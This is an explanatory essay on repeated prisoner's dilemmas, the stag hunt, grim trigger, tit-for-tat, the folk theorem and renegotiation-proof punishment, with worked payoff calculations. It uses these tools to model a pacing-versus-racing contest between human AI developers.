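# Repeated play, the shadow of the future and the AI race: when a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem

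## The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and repeated play

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other will. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the two games to study cooperation where no authority can enforce a promise, as between rival states or firms that share a market. Much of the theory concerns whether the players meet once or repeatedly, because two players who would betray each other in a single encounter may cooperate for years if each expects to meet the other again. The same games are used to model the race to build advanced AI, where it is less certain that the players will meet again.

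### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story to present the game to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve more time than if they had stayed silent.

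In the general version, each side chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose, and each side's payoff depends on both choices. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which have become a standard illustration. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

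| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Neither player needs to know the other's character or even the other's payoffs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is enough for each to know its own.

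We can also find this result by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes where only one side cooperates are not equilibria either, because that side could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a side that switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, even though both sides would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

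In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters (T > R > P > S). In repeated play their sizes matter too, so Axelrod also requires that R exceed the average of T and S (here, 3 against 2.5). Without this condition, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout.

"Cooperation" here is a technical term for how the players treat each other. Two firms that tacitly agree to keep prices high are cooperating, at their customers' expense. Axelrod notes that outsiders will sometimes want to use the theory to break up cooperation.

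### The stag hunt

The second game takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs, with hunting stag as cooperation and hunting hare as defection:

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
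| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, R exceeds T. A hunter whose partner goes after the stag gets 4 by joining in and only 3 by leaving, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag while the partner hunts hares gets nothing. (If players may also choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4.) Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium to the hare equilibrium, but neither has a dominant strategy, because the best choice depends on what the other does.

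In the stag hunt, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whether A should cooperate depends on how likely B is to cooperate. Let p be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. Hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if p is above three quarters. If A puts the odds of B cooperating at two to one, p is only two thirds and A should hunt hare, so doubt alone can prevent cooperation that both players want.

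In the prisoner's dilemma, if A expects B to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to A and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore always better, by 1 + p, and A gains slightly more from it the more A trusts B to cooperate. The gain rises from 1 point when A is sure that B will defect to 2 points when A is sure that B will cooperate.

The two games therefore need different remedies. In a stag hunt, credible news that B means to cooperate is enough for A to cooperate too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same news gives A no reason to cooperate, because A can get 5 points by defecting. A pact between rivals that consists of reassurance (declarations, visits, open books) will work if they are in a stag hunt, but in a single-round prisoner's dilemma it will fail unless it also changes what each side stands to gain.

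According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some game theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, argue that if cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, then the problem of how rational players could achieve it has no solution. They think people who want to understand cooperation that is difficult but possible should study games like the stag hunt instead. That seems right for a single round, but it leaves open what happens when the players expect to play more than one.

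### Repeated play and the weight of the next round

David Hume described a prisoner's dilemma in the eighteenth century, before the game had a name. Two farmers have neighbouring fields, one ripening today and the other tomorrow, and each would profit from the other's help. But the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so both lose part of the harvest. The farmer whose field ripens first sees whether his neighbour has helped before making his own choice, but this doesn't solve the problem. He would have a reason to return the help if they faced another harvest together next year and his neighbour remembered what he had done.

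Game theorists call a single round the stage game and the whole series of rounds a repeated game. Repetition lets a player adopt a conditional strategy, a rule that makes its next move depend on what the other side has done. Defecting in one round can then lower a player's payoffs in later rounds, and if players care enough about those later payoffs, this threat can make cooperation an equilibrium.

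Repeating a prisoner's dilemma does not help sustain cooperation if both sides know how many rounds there will be. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a game of twenty rounds. Both sides defect in the twentieth because there are no later rounds to influence. Since they will defect in the twentieth whatever happens in the nineteenth, they have no reason to cooperate in the nineteenth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. It breaks down only if no round is certain to be the last.

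Uncertainty about when the game will end is not always enough either. Rasmusen contrasts a game that is sure to end before a known date, though nobody knows exactly when, with one that has the same small probability of ending after every round. The first still behaves like a finite game because the maximum number of rounds left keeps shrinking. In the second, the expected number of rounds left is the same after a hundred rounds as it was at the start.

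The continuation weight, written δ (Axelrod writes w), is how much the next round counts relative to the present one. It is a player's patience multiplied by the probability that there will be a next round. Patience matters because players usually value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it. The next round may never happen, since one of the parties may die, go bankrupt or move away. If a side values a payoff in the next round at 95 percent of the same payoff now, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the next round will take place, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

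A payoff two rounds ahead gets the weight δ², one three rounds ahead δ³, and so on. One point in every round is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ) for any δ below one. With δ at 0.9, steady mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30 points, and 27 of them come from later rounds. With δ at 0.3, the same stream is worth about 4.3 points, and only 1.3 of them come from later rounds, so a player has little to lose by ending the cooperation.

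Impatience and a probable end to the game reduce the value of future payoffs in the same way. Rasmusen gives the example of an impatient player with an interest rate of 1,000 percent, for whom a payment next year is worth only an eleventh of a payment today, so the game is almost a single-round game. A perfectly patient player who sees a one-in-eleven chance of meeting the other side again would discount the future by the same amount.

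The two components have different causes, though, and respond to different measures. More frequent rounds raise δ by shortening the wait between them. Suppose a government values a benefit two years away half as much as the same benefit today. If it deals with its rival once a year, the waiting alone lowers δ to about 0.71. If they deal with each other every month, it lowers δ only to about 0.97. Axelrod therefore recommends splitting an arms-control treaty into many small steps, which also reduces what either side can gain by cheating on any one step. These measures do little to sustain cooperation when one side expects the relationship to end.

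Axelrod gives examples of the second problem. When a manufacturer starts to go under, even its best customers stop paying and claim that the goods are defective. According to Caesar, Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects were hopeless. In both cases, people stopped cooperating because they no longer expected to deal with the other party again, or at least not with one strong enough to punish them, rather than because they had become less patient.

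The influence of expected later rounds on today's choice is usually called the shadow of the future, and the shadow is longer when δ is higher. Axelrod's work in the 1980s popularized the phrase. He published the main theorems in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* (1981). In the first chapter of his 1984 book, he writes that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and in the seventh, his first piece of advice for promoting cooperation is "Enlarge the shadow of the future". The idea of discounting is older, and Axelrod cites a 1970 article by the economist Martin Shubik for it. In his *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), Axelrod recalled that he had come to game theory out of concern with international politics, above all the risk of nuclear war.

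### Two sides in an AI race

Two AI developers, or two states that each back one, face the same choice with every new generation of systems. Each can pace, developing carefully at a rate safety work can match, or race, developing as fast as possible. If both pace, both get the benefits of the technology at a tolerable risk (R). If both race, neither gains on the other and both live with hastily built systems (P). If only one races, it gets ahead (T), while its rival falls behind and is still exposed to the risks of the racer's haste (S). If both sides rank these outcomes T > R > P > S, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma and racing is the dominant choice. This holds even if the sides have unequal stakes or measure them in different units. A side that feared an accident with its own systems enough to prefer joint pacing to racing alone would instead have the payoffs of a stag hunt.

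If rivals expect to compete over many generations of AI systems, the shadow of the future gives them a reason to pace themselves that a single round would not. But Axelrod's framework assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game, so each can always answer a defection later. Advanced AI might give one side a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other side can no longer catch up, retaliate or refuse terms. The winner would then have no later round to fear. If both sides see such a lead coming, each may treat the present round as the last one that counts, well before anybody has won, and this could undo what repetition achieves.

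## How the threat of retaliation makes cooperation an equilibrium

Suppose for now that no lead is decisive, so each side can always respond to the other's last move. A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and no round is certain to be the last. The simplest threat is grim trigger, a conditional strategy of cooperating until either side defects, then defecting in every later round. If B plays grim trigger, A has to weigh the gain from defecting in one round against the loss of cooperation in all later rounds.

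### Grim trigger

If A cooperates in every round, B does too, and A gets R each time, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total.

If A defects now, A gets T in this round. B then defects in every later round, and A's best answer is to defect as well, which pays P a round. These later payments start one round from now, so they are worth δP/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good for A when

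R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. At 0.5, both are worth 6. A has nothing to gain by waiting to defect later, because A faces the same choice with the same payoffs in every round until someone defects.

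If A defects, it gains two points once (T − R) and then loses two points in every later round (R − P). The later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ is 0.5, so the gain and the losses balance at that threshold. A smaller temptation makes cooperation easier to sustain, and if T were 4, the threshold would fall to a third. If mutual defection gave each player 2 points instead of 1, the punishment would be milder and the threshold would rise to two thirds. Two AI developers who thought joint racing only slightly worse than joint pacing would therefore need to give future rounds very high weight to keep pacing, because neither could threaten the other with a much worse outcome.

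Rasmusen points out that grim trigger is the heaviest punishment the players can impose. If δ is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in every round, no other conditional strategy can sustain it either.

### Whether the threat is credible

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that B would not want to carry out, because B never has to carry it out if it works. Game theorists therefore use a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a pair of strategies to be a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players would never reach if they followed those strategies.

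When δ is at or above the threshold, neither side gains by departing from grim trigger, whatever has happened so far. The calculation above shows this for the case where nobody has defected. Once somebody has, each side expects the other to defect for ever. A side that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1 in that round, and it would not restore the other's cooperation. So B does best to carry out the threat, and A, who defected first, does best to keep defecting. The threat is credible because permanent mutual defection repeats the one-shot equilibrium in every round.

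### Tit-for-tat

Under grim trigger, a player never cooperates again once the other side has defected. Under tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's computer tournament, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, so a side that has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating once while the other retaliates.

B's next move depends only on A's last one, so A needs to compare only three plans: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, defecting when B is about to cooperate and cooperating when B is about to defect.

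| A's plan against tit-for-tat | A's payoffs | Value at δ = 0.9 | Value at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14 | 6.5 |
| Alternate | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 | 7.8 |

Against tit-for-tat, always defecting brings A the same payoffs as defecting against grim trigger, so A avoids it under the same condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If A instead alternates between defecting and cooperating, it earns T + δS over each pair of rounds, compared with R + δR from steady cooperation. Alternating is therefore no better than cooperating when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. Axelrod proved in 1981 that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. With his payoffs the second condition is stricter, so tit-for-tat requires more patient players than grim trigger does. At a δ of 0.6, for example,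 only grim trigger sustains cooperation.

Tit-for-tat also fails subgame perfection. Suppose B defects once by mistake and both sides then follow tit-for-tat. In the next round, A copies B's defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation, and they swap moves every round after that. At a δ of 0.9, A gets 26.3 points by retaliating but would get 30 by ignoring the mistake. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only when δ is at least 2/3, and at any δ above 2/3 A does better by forgiving than by retaliating.

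Even at exactly 2/3, tit-for-tat fails after a round in which both sides have defected. If both keep following it, they defect for ever and get 3 points each, but either could get 6 by cooperating once and starting the alternation. So with these payoffs, there is always some situation in which a tit-for-tat player would do better to abandon the strategy.

### The folk theorem

Threats can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation, and the folk theorem describes the full range. It is stated in terms of average payoffs per round, calculated by multiplying a player's discounted total by 1 − δ. A pair of averages is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feasible pairs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

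A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they know the other's move and respond as well as possible. The worst B can do to A is defect. A's best response is to defect too, which earns 1 point, so A's minmax payoff is 1. A can guarantee itself that much, so no equilibrium gives A a lower average.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the following for two players. Take any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than its minmax payoff. There is then some value of δ below one such that, for every higher δ, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those averages. (The players may need a public coin toss to coordinate their moves. Without one, they can still come as close to the averages as they like by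 varying their moves over time.)

With Axelrod's payoffs, the theorem covers every point in the four-sided figure that gives both sides more than 1. One such point is mutual cooperation. Another is taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each side an average of about 2.5. If any departure from the pattern led to permanent defection, a δ of 0.25 would be enough to sustain it, because the side whose turn it is to lose gives up one point now and gets five in the next round. The theorem also allows much less equal arrangements. Suppose that in every five rounds A exploits B three times and both cooperate twice. A then averages about 4.2 points and B about 1.2. If B is patient enough, it accepts this, because defecting would leave it with 1.

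To prove the theorem, Fudenberg and Maskin use a temporary punishment. After a defection, each side holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original pattern. If either side departs from the punishment, the punishment restarts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is mutual defection. At a δ of 0.9, two rounds are enough, because the defector loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 points, more than the 2 gained by defecting. Retaliation can therefore be credible and brief, as long as the players are patient.

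#### How the theorem developed

The idea is nearly as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two people play a version of the game a hundred times. The players both cooperated in 60 rounds and reached the one-shot Nash equilibrium in only 14, and Flood concluded that the equilibrium was a poor prediction. His report includes John Nash's reply as a long footnote, which Skyrms (2022) recounts in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future*. Nash argued that the players had really played one large game of many moves. He described grim trigger and observed that it is an equilibrium in "a game with an indeterminate stop point", or in an infinite game where players discount later payoffs.

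The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, and nobody could say where it came from. James Friedman (1971) proved a version with discounting in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the stage game by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although they are also subgame perfect.

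According to Skyrms, Friedman also allowed the stage game and the discounting to change from round to round, as long as the punishment always outweighs the temptation. This version suits an AI race better than the standard one because the stakes change with each generation of systems.

In some games, players can hold a defector's payoff below its one-shot equilibrium level. These harsher threats would sustain more outcomes, but only if the punishers would carry them out. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that players who do not discount the future at all will do so if anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this scheme can fail once players discount even slightly. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, each further punishment has to be longer than the one before, and players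 discount its distant rounds too heavily to be deterred by them.

Their own fixed-length punishment solves this for any two-player game. With three or more players, they need a further condition, because players must be able to reward those who punish. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can hurt a defector without suffering just as much. For the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the refinement adds nothing to Friedman's result, since the one-shot equilibrium payoff and the minmax payoff are both 1.

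All these results assume that each side sees what the other has done. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal, provided that cheating by one side affects the signal differently from cheating by the other.

#### Why the theorem predicts nothing

The folk theorem shows that rivals who expect to keep meeting can cooperate in equilibrium if they are patient enough, but it doesn't show that they will. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. If B defects in every round whatever A does, A can do no better than defect in every round too. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour does. The theorem is consistent with two rivals cooperating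 for ten years, fighting for ten years or taking turns.

We have to calculate how patient the players in a given rivalry must be from their payoffs, as with the thresholds of 0.5 and 2/3 above.

### A known last round and a small doubt

When both sides know which round will be the last, cooperation unravels from the end, as in Rasmusen's game of twenty rounds. Grim trigger cannot prevent this. If all rounds count equally, each side would get 60 points if both kept to grim trigger, but A would get 62 by defecting in the twentieth round, when B can no longer retaliate. Reasoning back from this last defection to the first round is called backward induction. Rasmusen shows that its conclusion doesn't depend on subgame perfection, because no Nash equilibrium of the game leads to any cooperation, even if the players could bluff.

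Backward induction cannot start if the game has no known last round. If two perfectly patient players face the same chance of the game ending after every round, their δ is the probability that the game continues, and grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as δ is at least one half. At one half, the game lasts only two rounds on average, yet players can still sustain cooperation, which they could not do in a game they knew would last exactly a million rounds. Rasmusen adds that the chance of ending may vary from round to round, as long as it never becomes too large.

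Backward induction also depends on what the players believe about each other, because always defecting is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game. If B played grim trigger for all twenty rounds, A would get 24 points by always defecting and 62 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. A defects from the start only because A is sure that B will reason backwards, that B is sure of the same about A, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is enough to make cooperation possible. Nash had already suspected that a hundred rounds were too many for real players to reason through. He also called grim trigger very nearly an equilibrium in such a game. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who sticks to it against another grim-trigger player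 gives up only 2 points out of about 300.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, instead made one player uncertain about the other. Both players know the number of rounds, but B thinks there is a small probability, ε, that A can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, A is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff.

If A ever defects without provocation, B learns that A is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. A therefore has a reason to protect its reputation. B can cooperate until A defects and then defect for good. If A is a tit-for-tat player, this strategy gives B full cooperation to the end. If A is an ordinary player, B receives the sucker's payoff once. When many rounds remain, the risk is worth taking even if ε is small. An ordinary A can see this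 and does better by imitating a tit-for-tat player, because the gain from imitation grows with the number of rounds left, while the gain from defecting does not.

Kreps and colleagues calculate how long cooperation lasts. They set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1, and write a for the temptation payoff, b for the sucker's payoff and ε for the probability B assigns to A being a tit-for-tat player. An ordinary A is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε rounds remain. On this scale, Axelrod's payoffs become a = 2 and b = −0.5, so the threshold is 62 rounds if ε is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent.

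The maximum number of rounds with defection depends on the doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so defection takes up only a small part of a long game. With a doubt of 10 percent, two players in a game of 1,000 rounds would cooperate in at least the first 937, provided they do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both than another one. In a game of twenty rounds, the same doubt does not guarantee any cooperation. But Kreps and colleagues point out that these bounds are loose, and in one of their examples they expect defection only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller's laboratory test in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* supported the model.

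Even if B knows that A is an ordinary player, A has a reason to keep up the pretence, and B has a reason to play along, as long as A is not sure that B knows.

The outcome depends heavily on the kind of doubt, though. In a second model, each side thinks there is a small chance that the other has stag hunt payoffs, meaning that it would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is defection throughout, and cooperation is impossible unless both sides have this doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, in a game of known length, a theorist can produce nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing what kind of odd behaviour the players suspect in each other. Rival AI developers probably wonder more about whether the other side sincerely prefers joint pacing than about whether it is committed to tit-for-tat.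 If so, they are closer to the second model, where doubt makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Renegotiating the punishment

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one side would abandon on its own, but not threats that both sides would agree to abandon. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses this as an objection to grim trigger. After A has defected, permanent defection gives each side 1 point a round, while renewed cooperation would give each 3. If they can talk, one of them will propose returning to cooperation, and the other will gain by agreeing. But if A can foresee this, the threat of permanent defection won't deter A, and cooperation fails from the start.

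Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria that are weakly renegotiation-proof. An equilibrium qualifies if the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to the play it prescribes at some other point. Grim trigger fails because, during the punishment, both sides would rather return to the cooperation it prescribes at the start.

A punishment that benefits the victim solves this. Suppose that after defecting, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and that both then return to cooperation. If A refuses, the penance starts again. At a δ of 0.9, the penance and the cooperation that follows are worth 27 points to A and 32 to B. Forgiving A at once would give each of them 30, so B will not agree to it. A accepts the penance because refusing would leave it with 25.3. A has no reason to defect in the first place, since defecting and then doing penance is worth 29.3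 points, slightly less than the 30 from steady cooperation.

Less patient players need a harsher penance, up to a limit. A will not accept one that leaves it averaging less than 1 point a round, because it could get 1 by always defecting. A penance that leaves A with exactly 1 deters it as strongly as grim trigger would. Farrell and Maskin claimed in an early draft that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) showed that it could, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) and agreed that cooperation survives for the same values of δ as before, which with Axelrod's payoffs are 0.5 and above.

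The objection has more force in other games. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete on price, renegotiation rules out any split of the full monopoly profit that gives one firm less than about a third. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions (*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, 2019). Van Damme's result for the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on that proof.

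The penance requires more of the offender than grim trigger does, because the offender has to cooperate in its own punishment. An AI developer that had broken a pacing agreement would have to hold back while its rival raced. It would accept this only if it expected joint pacing to resume afterwards, and if the rival could not use the interval to gain a permanent lead.

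## In what sense the repeated dilemma is a stag hunt

Patient rivals can either sustain cooperation or defect forever in equilibrium. A stag hunt has the same pair of outcomes. The similarity is easiest to see if each side has only two plans for the whole game, grim trigger (Grim) and Always Defect.

### The game over whole strategies

With Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, two Grim players get 30 points each, as before, and a player who always defects against Grim gets 14. The Grim player in that pairing gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. Two players who always defect get 10 each.

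| δ = 0.9 | B plays Grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Grim | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| A always defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

If B plays Grim, A gets 30 by playing Grim and 14 by always defecting. If B always defects, A gets 10 by always defecting and 9 by playing Grim. Each side does better by matching the other, and both prefer the 30 they get when both play Grim to the 10 they get when both always defect, so this is a stag hunt. At a δ of 0.4, the same two plans give a different game.

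| δ = 0.4 | B plays Grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Grim | 5, 5 | 0.67, 5.67 |
| A always defects | 5.67, 0.67 | 1.67, 1.67 |

Always Defect is now better for A whatever B does, although both players would prefer a payoff of 5 to one of 1.67, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt at a δ of 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger.

Patience affects A's choice only when B plays Grim. If B always defects, A scores one point less (P − S) with Grim than with Always Defect in the first round and the same afterwards, whatever δ is. If B plays Grim, A scores 0.67 points less with Grim than with Always Defect when δ is 0.4, but 16 points more when δ is 0.9.

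The payoffs of each round are the same in both tables. Even in the fiftieth round of a successful partnership, A would get 5 points for that round by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The temptation to defect therefore remains, but repetition also lets the players choose between plans for the whole series, and that choice has the structure of a stag hunt when later rounds matter enough.

A prisoner's dilemma can also become a stag hunt without any threats. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms 2004) describes John Maynard Smith's model of mice that live in haystacks. Two mice found a colony in each haystack, and they and their descendants play a prisoner's dilemma in which a mouse's payoff is its number of offspring. Two cooperators have two offspring each, two defectors have one each, and a defector paired with a cooperator has three while the cooperator has none. If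 the farmer clears the haystacks after one generation, defection gives a founder the most offspring whatever its partner does. If he clears them after two, a cooperative founder paired with another has four grandchildren, while a defector paired with a cooperator has only three. The founders are then in a stag hunt, even though each generation plays a prisoner's dilemma.

### Taylor, Skyrms and Sen

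The political theorist Michael Taylor analysed the repeated dilemma in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), before Axelrod published his theorems. In the revised version, *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), Taylor considers players who can choose only tit-for-tat or Always Defect. If they are patient enough, each ranks mutual tit-for-tat first, Always Defect against tit-for-tat second, mutual Always Defect third and tit-for-tat against Always Defect last. Taylor points out that this ranking makes the repeated game an assurance game, and that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma if the players are too impatient.

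Brian Skyrms made the idea better known among philosophers. His address *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), which became the first chapter of his 2004 book, finds it in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it, and replied that nobody will knowingly accept such a person into a society formed for peace and defence. As Skyrms reads him, Hobbes thinks the Foole's mistake is to consider one round instead of the whole series, and doesn't dispute his idea of rationality. Skyrms puts this into a payoff matrix with two strategies, Always Defect and a trigger strategy. With a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, the game is a stag hunt.

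Taylor and Skyrms draw different conclusions from nearly the same matrix. Taylor argues that since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, neither would expect the other to defect, so they would cooperate. Skyrms thinks the shadow of the future replaces one problem of cooperation with another. Hobbes's argument persuades the Foole only if the Foole believes that the people around him aren't fools too, and a player guarding against the worst case will still always defect.

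Skyrms seems to have the stronger argument. Taylor himself says that an equilibrium will be the outcome if every player expects it, but a player who prefers cooperation may still doubt that the other side will begin to cooperate. This doubt can reinforce itself, because one side may defect only out of fear that the other will. Agreement about which equilibrium is better surely helps, but it does not settle what each side expects.

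Skyrms traces the name "assurance game" to a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen on how much a society should save for future generations. Sen compared a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each person prefers not to save whatever the others do, with a game in which each person is willing to save as long as the others do, and needs only the assurance that they will. The second game depends on what people prefer in a single round, so it would still be an assurance game if the players never met again and had no retaliation to fear.

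### The strategies left out

A repeated game offers far more than two plans. Taylor notes that the number of strategies is infinite. Even with only five rounds, each player in a prisoner's dilemma has over two billion, according to a count by Robert Sugden that Rasmusen quotes. A strategy must specify one move for the first round, one for each of the other side's two possible first moves in the second, one for each of four possible histories in the third, then eight moves for the fourth and sixteen for the fifth. That makes 31 instructions with two options each, and 2³¹ is about 2.1 billion.

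Leaving strategies out can make a game look like a stag hunt when it isn't one. At δ = 0.6, a matrix with only tit-for-tat and Always Defect is a stag hunt, because each strategy is the better reply to itself. But mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the full game at that δ, because a player does better by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Taylor checks for this alternating response before he accepts tit-for-tat as an equilibrium.

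Grim does not have this weakness when δ is at least 0.5, and mutual defection is an equilibrium at any δ. So both equilibria of the stag hunt between Grim and Always Defect are also equilibria of the full game.

Whether cooperation lasts is a separate question, which we can examine by adding a third strategy, Always Cooperate, that never retaliates. The table shows the payoff to the player using the strategy on the left when δ is 0.9.

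| | Against Grim | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Suppose the members of a large population play in pairs, and successful strategies spread. As long as the population contains only Grim players and unconditional cooperators, everybody gets 30 points. Because the two strategies do equally well, the unconditional cooperators' share can drift upwards by chance. A defector who then joins gets 14 points against each Grim player and 50 against each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, the defector averages more than 30 points and defection spreads.

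Defectors don't necessarily take over for good. When they are common, unconditional cooperators do worst, and if enough Grim players remain, they can drive the defectors out again. The two-strategy matrix can't represent these changes, and from it alone one would conclude that a population that has learned to cooperate is safe from a few defectors.

Between two rivals, the counterpart of drift occurs when one side keeps cooperating but loses the will or the means to retaliate. Its conduct looks the same as before, because neither side retaliates while both cooperate. If the means of retaliation are expensive, each side has a reason to let them lapse. Two AI developers who had paced themselves for years might dismiss the staff and give up the computing capacity they would need to start racing. If either found out that the other had done this, it would have more to gain by defecting.

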